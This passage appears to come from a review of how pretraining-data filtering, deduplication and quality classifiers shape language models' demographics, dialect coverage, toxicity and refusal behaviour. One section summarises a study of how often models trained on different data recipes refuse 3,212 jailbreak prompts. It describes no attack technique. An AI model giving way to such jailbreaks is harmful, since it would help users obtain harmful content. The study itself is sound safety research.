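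However, the effect on the overall balance is small. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Applying the removal rates in the table to the size of each group gives 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the harm filter that removes the most, and 24.7% after the WebText classifier. The quality classifier shifts the balance about ten times as far, and toward women. Stranisci and Hardmeier do not explain why it removes more mentions of men, but they argue that this cannot be a side effect of removing harmful text, since the classifier leaves most of that text in place.

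The harm filters have a more noticeable effect on the context in which women appear. Among Western women in the removed text, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not one of their five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Models were similarly overrepresented among post-colonial women in the removed text. The men in the removed text had much the same occupations as men in the whole corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that losing such text is not necessarily bad.

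The experiment covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, where men and Westerners are overrepresented. The follow-up partly fills this gap by searching for words that describe groups, such as nationalities and gender identities. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. HateBase and Dolma's classifier both flagged slightly fewer of the transgender sentences than the cisgender ones (3.5% versus 5.7% for HateBase, and 20.5% versus 23.0% for Dolma's classifier).

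Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The rates show which filters flagged a group's sentences within that set, but not how likely a sentence about a transgender person is to be flagged at all.

### The dialects that C4's word list removed

The Shutterstock list has been studied for longer. Its compilers wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, but C4's developers used it to remove web pages. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

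The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that contained "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled removals were therefore what the list's users intended, but the unintended ones included pages about same-sex marriage.

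Using a classifier trained on tweets and census data, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English.

The classifier is a weak point. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English read pages from C4 that the same kind of classifier had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it had given at least 0.9. Many of the pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore describes a mixture of real dialect and text that shares some of its vocabulary, and the rate for the dialect itself could be higher or lower.

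Differences between whole corpora are much larger than the effect of this one list. Using the same imperfect measure, Deas and colleagues estimated that 0.11% of documents in C4 were in African American English without the list and 0.07% with it. The share was about 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only highly educational pages. Those two shares differ by a factor of about 200, although the corpora were built for the same purpose. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American English.

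### Whose writing a quality classifier prefers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used a rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality classifier to score 910,000 high-school newspaper articles from 1,410 schools. Schools in wealthier and more educated areas tended to score higher, but the differences were modest. With other factors held constant, a school's average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

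Topic and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which would penalize most forum posts. The classifier did not reliably distinguish trustworthy news sites from untrustworthy ones. It also gave low scores to Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no single standard of quality suits every use of a language model.

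*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) showed on a much larger scale that the preference for certain topics comes from the reference texts. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six of the filters judged quality and four identified English. To compare classifiers that score on different scales, they examined whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top tenth, and whose would be removed if the developer dropped the bottom tenth.

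A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit put 43% of game developers' pages in the top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. A classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured research, film and music. The scoring method matters as well as the reference text. Lucy and colleagues also scored pages by how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicted them. Across topics, these scores correlated at only 0.38 with the Wikipedia classifier's scores, so the two filters ranked topics quite differently even though both used Wikipedia as the standard for good text.

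Nearly all the filters scored pages by individuals higher than professionally edited pages from organisations, even within the same topic, which was the opposite of what Lucy and colleagues had expected. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its websites' scores. However, one language identification tool was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified product and place names as another language and partly because many of the pages really were bilingual.

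Lucy and colleagues, like Stranisci and Hardmeier, ran each filter on its own, but in a real pipeline each filter receives only the pages that earlier filters kept. A bilingual shop page from Taiwan, for example, may be removed before it reaches the quality classifier. The separate removal rates could therefore overstate or understate the filters' combined effects, and measuring those effects requires running whole pipelines.

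## Twenty-five data recipes: deduplication, quality classifiers and chance

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 "data recipes", each a corpus with its own sources, deduplication and filtering. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. All models of a given size share the same design and training settings, so any difference between them comes from the data or from chance. The largest models were each trained on 100 billion tokens, and the project took about 820,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

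| Starting corpus | Recipes | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 5 | Complete, or without code, code and mathematics, Reddit, or Flan (instructions with answers) |
| C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-Pro, an extended Dolma 1.6 | 5 | One recipe each |
| RefinedWeb plus Dolma's Common Crawl pages | 5 | No quality classifier, or the top 10% or 20% of pages by one of three classifiers |
| DCLM-Baseline | 7 | As released, or filtered again with DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's classifier at several thresholds |
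| DCLM-Baseline mixed with Dolma 1.7 | 3 | 25%, 50% or 75% DCLM |

This comes close to a multiverse of pipelines, but it doesn't cover every combination of choices. The third row is the cleanest comparison because only the quality classifier, its training data and its threshold change. C4 and RefinedWeb, by contrast, differ in page age, cleaning rules and deduplication. No two recipes differ only in deduplication, text extractor or toxicity classifier, so nobody can divide the variance among those choices as Simson and colleagues did for their insurance models.

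### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers cannot afford to try every corpus at full size. They train small models on each candidate and assume that the ranking will hold for a large one. Magnusson and colleagues tested that assumption with a measure called decision accuracy. For each pair of recipes $(A, B)$, the true winner is the one whose three 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models pick the same winner:

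$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\#\{\text{pairs with } (\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B)\,(y_A - y_B) > 0\}}{\#\{\text{all pairs}\}}$$

Here $y$ is the score at 1 billion parameters and $\hat{y}$ is the score predicted from the small models. The product is positive when the small and large models rank the two recipes in the same order. Guessing would get the order right 50% of the time.

Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two recipes would do better in the large runs about 80% of the time. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 240 predictions were right and 60 were wrong. The small runs used about 2% as much compute as the large ones. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes were no more accurate with the same compute.

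All these scores measure ability, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Magnusson and colleagues leave possible biases to future research. We therefore can't tell from the 80% figure whether small models can be used to predict which recipe makes a large model more deceptive or partisan.

The researchers' analysis of why some tests work better than others does apply to tests of misalignment. A test ranks recipes reliably if the recipes' scores are far apart and repeated runs on one recipe give similar scores. Changing how a test is scored can make it more reliable. Two programming tests were nearly useless for small models when the researchers counted correct answers, but gave about 80% decision accuracy when they used the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Similarly, researchers could score a forced-choice test of misalignment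 by the probability that the model assigns to the misaligned action.

### How much two runs on the same data differ

At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes on most of the tests. If two runs on the same data each vary by that much, the gap between them has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ points. About one pair in twenty will then differ by more than 5.5 points by chance, which is larger than many published differences between corpora.

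*Physics of Language Models* (2025) likewise reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, even when all the runs used the same data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared sets of five models with 300 million parameters and found that changing either the starting weights or the data order alone made the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) vary almost as much as changing both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did.

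*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of seeds. It extended Pythia, an open family of models trained on the Pile, to ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, for 50 runs in all. Most runs of a given size developed in the same way and ended with similar scores. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the loss suddenly jumped during training and the final scores were clearly worse. A researcher who compared one filtered and one unfiltered model, and happened to draw one of those two seeds, would have wrongly attributed the worse scores to the data.

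Even models with nearly the same score often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5.

Scores on the gender bias tests, the study's closest measure of a disposition, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are too small and poorly made, and that the models' actual biases differ less than the scores do. That is plausible, but comparing seeds alone cannot confirm it, because scores would vary whether the test was noisy or the disposition itself varied.

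Chance can even reverse the direction of an effect. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) studied a proposal to help models learn faster by training them briefly on artificial strings of brackets before real text. For their smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of human language, artificial language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), with three seeds each. In 22 of the 48, the extra training helped with some seeds and hurt with others. These models were badly undertrained, which may have made them less stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect had the same direction across three seeds at 3 billion parameters.

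Some differences between pipelines are clearly too large to be due to chance. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two methods of cleaning web pages, using five 400-million-parameter models for each method, trained with different random seeds. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every model trained on the higher-scoring corpus beat every model trained on the other.

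### Refusal in models from all 25 recipes

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used the DataDecide models to study a disposition, the refusal of harmful requests. They took the 1-billion-parameter models from all 25 recipes and all three seeds, and gave each the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Each of the resulting 150 models gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal.

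The recipe explained 49% of the variance in how often models refused, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the order of the post-training examples explained the remaining 19%. In the notation used earlier for pipelines and seeds, the recipe's share corresponds to $\theta_s$ and the other two to $u_{s,r}$. So the choice of data affects refusal even after post-training, but chance matters about as much. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval for the recipe of 12% to 70%.

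An experiment with one model per recipe would often give the wrong answer. The recipes' average rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model typically missed its recipe's average by 3.44 points. If both quantities follow a bell curve, with standard deviations $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_u$, the probability of ranking two recipes in the wrong order is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_\theta}\right) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{3.44}{3.5}\right) \approx 25\%$$

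Chang and colleagues counted the actual reversals and found a rate of 23.4%. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the typical error falls to 1.99 points, and the formula predicts that about one ranking in six will be wrong.

Which prompts a model refuses depends much more on the run than on the recipe. Chang and colleagues correlated the models' refusal rates prompt by prompt. The correlation was 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in post-training order, 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same recipe, and 0.779 between models trained on different recipes. Repeating a run with its original seed raised the correlation only to about 0.84, because the chips do not calculate in exactly the same way each time.

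One reason for caution is that the classifier missed many refusals. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 52.8%, and a check against human labels lowered that to 27.8%, though the researchers corrected for this before dividing up the variance. Another is that the recipes differ in many ways, so the 49% is the effect of whole corpora, and no part of it can be credited to a particular filter. The result also doesn't show how much the same recipes affect bias, toxicity or political opinions, because it only covers refusal.

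### How deduplication works

Deduplication is one of the choices bundled into those recipes. Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies take more work. Suppose two health sites carry these sentences:

- take the tablet with food every morning
- take the tablet with water every morning

A common method, MinHash, compares them as follows.

1. **Cut the text into overlapping phrases.** With two-word phrases, each sentence has six: "take the", "the tablet", and so on.
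2. **Define the similarity.** This is the number of phrases that the texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The sentences share four phrases out of eight, so their similarity is $J = 4/8 = 0.5$. One changed word matters much less on a long page. Two 500-word pages that differ in one word in the middle would have a similarity of about 0.99.
3. **Replace each text with a short signature.** Comparing every pair is impossible, since the 38.7 billion pages in Olmo 3's pool form about $7 \times 10^{20}$ pairs. Instead, a formula called a hash function turns every phrase into a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each of the eight phrases is equally likely to have the smallest number. If it is one of the four shared phrases, both texts keep the same number, which happens with probability 4/8, exactly their similarity. Repeating this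 with many hash functions gives a list of numbers for each text.
4. **Look for matching groups of numbers.** The program splits each list into $b$ groups of $r$ numbers and treats two texts as near copies if any whole group matches. The probability of that is

$$1 - (1 - J^r)^b$$

5. **Keep one text from each cluster of near copies** and delete the rest.

With 14 groups of 8 numbers, the program catches 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75, more than 99.9% of pairs at 0.9, and 5% of pairs at 0.5. A threshold of "75%" is therefore only approximate. The last step is also arbitrary, because the surviving copy might be the original article or a version on a site that surrounds it with adverts. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the program may also put all three in one cluster even though A and C have little in common.

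Deduplication is best known for reducing memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage about 1,000 times as often if it appeared ten times in the training data as if it appeared once.

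Deduplication's effect on ability is less clear. The Pythia suite includes models trained on the Pile and models trained on a deduplicated version of it, and deduplication brought no clear benefit in benchmark scores.

Deduplication could also affect dispositions, since it changes how much each text counts. A manifesto copied to 500 websites counts 500 times in a raw crawl and perhaps once after deduplication. The DataDecide recipes cannot show whether this matters, because none of them isolates deduplication. The two versions of Pythia do, since one was trained on deduplicated data and the other was not. The PolyPythias runs, which used the Pile without deduplication, show how much such models differ by chance. Researchers could therefore test the effect on existing models at sizes up to 410 million parameters.

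### What a quality classifier selects

Quality classifiers also change how much each kind of text counts. Developers' usual assumption that a classifier finds web pages resembling its reference texts is only partly true, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (originally titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*).

If a classifier separates the reference texts from ordinary web pages as well as possible, its score for a page $x$ is

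$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of such a page among the reference texts and on the web. To take invented numbers, suppose news reports make up 10% of both. They score 0.5. Worked exam solutions make up 1% of the reference texts but only 0.01% of the web, so they score 0.99. The classifier prefers the exam solutions, even though news is ten times as common in the text that the developer chose as good. What it rewards is being unlike the rest of the web.

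Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on pages selected using several sets of reference texts, including collections of instructions and of explanations from Reddit. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, but often made the models worse at predicting the reference texts themselves. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

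In another experiment, they used a classifier to select the top 20% of web pages, then trained a second classifier with those pages as a new, very large set of reference texts. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the reference texts. They take this as evidence that filtered web text can be better than the "good" text it is supposed to resemble. But the reference texts were themselves loosely filtered web pages, so the comparison is partly between a strict filter and a mild one, which makes the result less surprising.

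The researchers also tested whether the classifier's scores measure general quality. If so, training on high-scoring pages should help a model predict even low-scoring pages. Training on good pages mostly had this effect when the researchers made the bad pages by scrambling words, but not when they used the classifier's scores to separate good pages from bad. The scores seem to reflect style and subject instead.

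A developer who picks reference texts for their tone or values therefore can't assume the model will share them, because the classifier may favour whatever is most distinctive about those texts, such as their format. None of these experiments measured disposition, and the effect of quality thresholds on toxic output would need to be tested separately.

### Whether filtering still helps at larger scale

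Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter, which requires a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the text. A repetition filter kept 45.3%, an English filter 28.2%, the RefinedWeb rules 13%, and the full DCLM pipeline 2.1%. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

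The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the first four filtered versions, however long training lasted. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. Even adding pages with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because scrambled pages still show which words occur together.

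The DCLM version contained only about 14 million tokens, which may have been far too few for a large model. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens, and the unfiltered sample still performed better. Scarcity is nonetheless central to their argument that a filter's benefit fades when a developer has so much computing power that the filtered text runs out and the model must train on it again.

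That point comes later with larger samples. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to overtake its RefinedWeb version, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over a 10-billion-token one. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, so filtering is still worthwhile for now. Two methods of extrapolation give that figure, but both rely on results from at most 10 billion tokens, and the pool is 24,000 times as large.

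These results limit what we can conclude from DataDecide. Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio, results from small models predicted those from large ones fairly well. But in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a developer who relied on the smallest models would have rejected the text that was best for the largest.

A lower loss does not mean that the filter has stopped affecting the model's character. In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues describe a large, well-trained model as one that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in proportion to the similar training texts that give that answer:

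$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} s(x, x_i)}{\sum_{j} s(x, x_j)}$$

where $s(x, x_i)$ is the similarity between the prompt and training text $i$. They use this to explain why unfiltered text does little harm to factual knowledge. When they looked for web pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

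Opinions have no such majority to protect them from filtering. Suppose 100 equally similar pages bear on a political question, 60 favouring one side and 40 the other. The formula predicts that a model will give the first side's answer 60% of the time. If a filter removes 30 of the 60 pages and none of the 40, that falls to 30 out of 70, or 43%. Mohri and colleagues did not test the formula on opinions, but if it holds there, making the model larger would not undo the shift.

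## Toxicity and quality thresholds in 28 models

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues published what was then the largest public experiment on pretraining data. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on text selected in different ways, and measured how capable the models were and how often they wrote something toxic. Their work is a good starting point for comparing many possible filters because they changed a filter's threshold in small steps and kept everything else the same.

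### The filters and the tests

They started from two corpora, C4 (without its usual word list) and the Pile, removed near copies, and then made one change at a time:

- They dropped documents that Perspective API scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3.
- They dropped C4 documents that a quality classifier scored above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. Google had used this classifier for its models GLaM and PaLM. It gives scores near 0 to text that resembles Wikipedia and books, and near 1 to text that doesn't.
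- They inverted each filter on C4, dropping the least toxic documents (below 0.06) or the highest-quality ones (below 0.5).
- They applied C4's word list.
- They dropped one of nine parts of the Pile, such as books or Wikipedia.

With both classifiers, a lower threshold is stricter. The remaining models used versions of C4 from different years.

To measure toxic output, they took openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of excerpts from web pages, and had each model continue each opening 25 times. The score is the percentage of openings with at least one continuation that Perspective API rated 0.5 or higher. With 25 attempts, even a rare behaviour produces a high score. If every continuation had the same probability $q$ of being toxic, the score would be

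$$1 - (1-q)^{25}$$

The model trained on unfiltered C4 scored 41.8% on harmless openings, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 2.1%. Longpre and colleagues also used openings that were already toxic, and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion, for which they counted the share of all continuations that were toxic. Their combined score is the average percentage change on these three measures. For the strictest toxicity filter on C4, it is

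$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{55.0 - 84.6}{84.6} + \frac{19.8 - 41.8}{41.8} + \frac{1.2 - 3.9}{3.9}\right) \approx -52\%$$

The other two measures assess a model's ability to recognise toxicity and to answer questions. For toxicity, the researchers fine-tuned the model on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and scored how well it separated toxic from harmless text in four test sets (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). For question answering, they fine-tuned it on a standard question set, Natural Questions, and averaged its results over 27 sets, including that one.

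### A specification curve from the results

The table orders the twelve filtered versions of C4 by the toxic output of the models trained on them. The changes are percentages relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4, and the share of text kept is measured in tokens.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
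| Toxicity 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not reported |
| Toxicity 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Quality 0.975 | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Quality 0.7 | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Inverse quality | 73% | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| Quality 0.95 | 84% | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
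| Quality 0.9 | 73% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The type of filter determines whether toxic output rises or falls, and for toxicity filters the threshold determines how much it changes. Within the recommended range of 0.3 to 0.9, a developer could have cut toxic output by 9% or by 52%.

Changes in question answering ranged from −3.1 for the inverse quality filter to +2.5 for the mildest quality filter, with a median of +0.2. Omitting the one test based on books, as the paper's 2024 version does, changes none of these averages by more than 0.2. All five filters that raised question answering by more than 0.2 also raised toxic output. A developer who chose among these filters by question answering alone would therefore have unintentionally made the model more toxic.

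Longpre and colleagues ran the same five toxicity thresholds and the word list on the Pile. With the unfiltered models, this gives a full grid of seven settings and two corpora, so the variance can be divided as described earlier. For the score on harmless openings, the filter setting accounts for 83% of the variance, the corpus for 10% and their interaction for 6%. The interaction comes mostly from the strictest threshold, which lowered the score by 22 points on C4 but only 13 on the Pile. These shares depend on which thresholds are in the grid, and each cell contains only one model.

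### Producing and recognising toxicity

Toxicity filtering made models less likely to write toxic text and worse at recognising it, as one would expect if abusive text teaches a model to do both. Across the twelve filters, the two effects correlate at 0.91, or 0.84 without the strictest filter.

C4 models lost little recognition until the threshold dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. At 0.5, they had two-thirds of the reduction in toxic output that they had at 0.3, with about a third of the loss in recognition. Most of the loss at 0.3 was on DynaHate, a dataset of hateful posts designed to be hard for classifiers, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 on one test set and from 84.2 to 75.6 on another. On ToxiGen, which covers subtler material such as stereotypes about minorities, scores fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. All these models had been fine-tuned on labelled examples from the same datasets, but this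 did not fully make up for what the filter had removed.

Developers who build moderation tools need models that recognise abuse. Longpre and colleagues advise them to use the inverse filter, which removes the least toxic 8% of the text. More generally, they recommend favouring recognition during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic output later.

An earlier experiment at DeepMind supports the second part of this advice. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered at toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The 0.05 threshold kept 22% of documents and reduced the share of harmless openings with a toxic continuation from 44% to 17%. They also tried filtering the output of a model trained on unfiltered data. The model wrote up to four continuations and a separate classifier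 picked a clean one, which reduced the share to 5%.

However, models that recognise toxicity about equally well can differ in how often they produce it. The C4 model with the strictest quality filter averaged 90.3 on the four toxicity recognition test sets, and the one with the inverse toxicity filter averaged 90.1, but the first wrote something toxic after 44.7% of harmless openings and the second after 49.6%. Developers may also be able to weaken the link between recognising and producing toxicity directly. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a way to train on toxic Reddit posts that is meant to teach a model to understand them without writing similar text.

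### Why a quality filter might raise toxic output

Quality filtering generally improved question answering and the recognition of toxic text, but it also made models' output more toxic, which surprised Longpre and colleagues. This may be because a filter that favours bookish text also favours strong language. In their measurements, books in the Pile scored 1.9 times the average for quality and 3.5 times the average for toxicity, since well-edited novels can contain plenty of swearing and sex.

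If that were so, removing the most bookish documents would make a model less toxic, but removing them with the inverse quality filter raised toxic output by 9.7%. Removing either end of the quality scale had much the same effect, so a document's place on that scale can't explain the result. Documents with high and low quality scores also contained similar amounts of profanity and toxicity. Longpre and colleagues conclude that one measure of quality is not enough and that different parts of the scale affect a model in different ways.

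All five increases are relative to a single unfiltered model, so if that model happened to score low, every filter would seem to raise toxicity. The paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, the toxic share is 3.4% in the table of quality filters and 3.9% in the table of toxicity filters. With the second set as the baseline, the five increases shrink from 7–11% to 3–6%. Some increase remains because the unfiltered model scored 41.8% on harmless openings in both tables, while the quality-filtered models scored 44.0% to 46.0%. But toxic output did not rise steadily as the quality filter became stricter, so the evidence that quality filters raise toxicity is much weaker than for the toxicity filters' effect.

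### Removing books or Wikipedia

Removing domains from the Pile had smaller effects. Toxic output fell by 6.2% without books and by 5.2% without OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. It rose by 4.2% without Wikipedia, although Wikipedia makes up only 2% of the text. The other six removals changed it by between −2.1% and +0.8%.

The directions make sense, since Wikipedia's average toxicity score is about 0.6 times the Pile's, but the sizes are less certain. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, the toxic share was 4.6% for the full Pile and 4.0% without books, with margins of error of 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

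Books were also useful, since removing them lowered toxicity recognition by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%. Filtering by toxicity is more precise than dropping a whole domain. A threshold of 0.9 removed 2.6% of the Pile and cut toxic output by 9.2%, while dropping all the books removed 7% and cut toxic output by 6.2%.

### Chance and the amount of data

Longpre and colleagues trained each model once because of the cost. Given how much models in DataDecide differed between seeds, a single result such as the 0.7% fall in question-answering performance at a threshold of 0.9 is weak evidence.

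The order of the results is much stronger evidence. On C4, toxic output fell with every step from 0.95 to 0.3. If the threshold made no difference, all possible orders of the five models would be equally likely, so the probability of this one is

$$\frac{1}{5!} = \frac{1}{120} \approx 0.008$$

The five Pile models, which were separate training runs, came out in the same order. The probability of both orderings occurring by chance is 1 in 14,400. Recognition and question answering also fell at every step, but those results come from the same models, so they don't independently confirm the pattern.

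A stricter threshold also leaves less text, so the smaller amount of data could explain the changes instead. Longpre and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the fall in question answering, but their training settings make it unlikely. Every model trained for 88,064 steps, each on 4,096 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 185 billion tokens regardless of the filter. Unfiltered C4 has 226 billion tokens, and a toxicity threshold of 0.7 leaves 194 billion, which is enough to complete training without repeating any text. The model trained at that threshold still had 23.8% lower toxic output and 1.2% lower question-answering performance than the model trained on unfiltered C4.

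At the strictest settings, models had to repeat text, going through the data about 1.3 times at a toxicity threshold of 0.3 and 1.8 times at a quality threshold of 0.7. The quality-filtered model repeated more text but still answered questions better than the unfiltered one. Question answering rose by 1.2% with the quality filter that kept 73% of the text, and fell by 2.0% with the toxicity filter that kept 76%. These filters kept similar amounts of text but had opposite effects, which suggests that the kind of text removed matters more than the amount.

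Work at Nvidia suggests that toxicity filters remove some useful text. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) labelled web pages from more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots by topic, quality and toxicity. Pages on "sensitive subjects", mostly news reports on topics such as war and protests, had the third-highest share of high-quality text of any topic, but the toxicity classifier also tended to flag them.

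If so, a developer might avoid the loss by considering quality and toxicity together. Parmar and colleagues selected pages that resembled high-quality, low-toxicity text and trained a model with 2 billion parameters on them. It averaged 55.6% on tests of ability, compared with 54.9% without the selection. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a loss. Longpre and colleagues never combined a toxicity filter with a quality filter, though many developers use both, so it's unclear from their results whether the two effects add up.

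### Filtering and scoring with the same classifier

Perspective API both filtered out the toxic documents and scored the models' output. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the tool and argue that using it for both filtering and evaluation hides its mistakes. Text that the tool wrongly flags is removed from the training data, and the model then gets a good score from the same tool for not writing it.

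In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 texts and the classifier flags 100 of them, of which 60 are abusive and 40 are harmless. It misses another 50 that are abusive but politely worded. Filtering the training data with the same classifier might halve both kinds of flagged text and leave the polite abuse unchanged. Measured toxicity would then fall by 50%, but actual abuse would fall by 27%, from 110 texts to 80.

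Perspective API's mistakes are systematic. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it disproportionately flags African American English, text about LGBTQ people and slurs that a group has reclaimed, and that it misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize. It also processed only the first 501 characters of a text. The average C4 document has about 2,600, so if a document of that length was sent in one piece, the API would have scored only about the first fifth.

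Two results suggest that the reduction in toxicity is nonetheless real. First, filtering with the word list, which does not use Perspective API, cut toxic output by 25.6% on C4 and 28.0% on the Pile. That is about as much as a Perspective threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 on C4, and slightly more than a threshold of 0.5 on the Pile. This evidence is only partly independent, because both tools react to swear words. Second, and more convincingly, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model, and these ratings improved along with the automatic scores.

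But the raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after the strongest measures, as one would expect if a larger share of those scores were false alarms. Welbl and colleagues also found that their detoxified models had become worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups, which toxicity scores don't measure.

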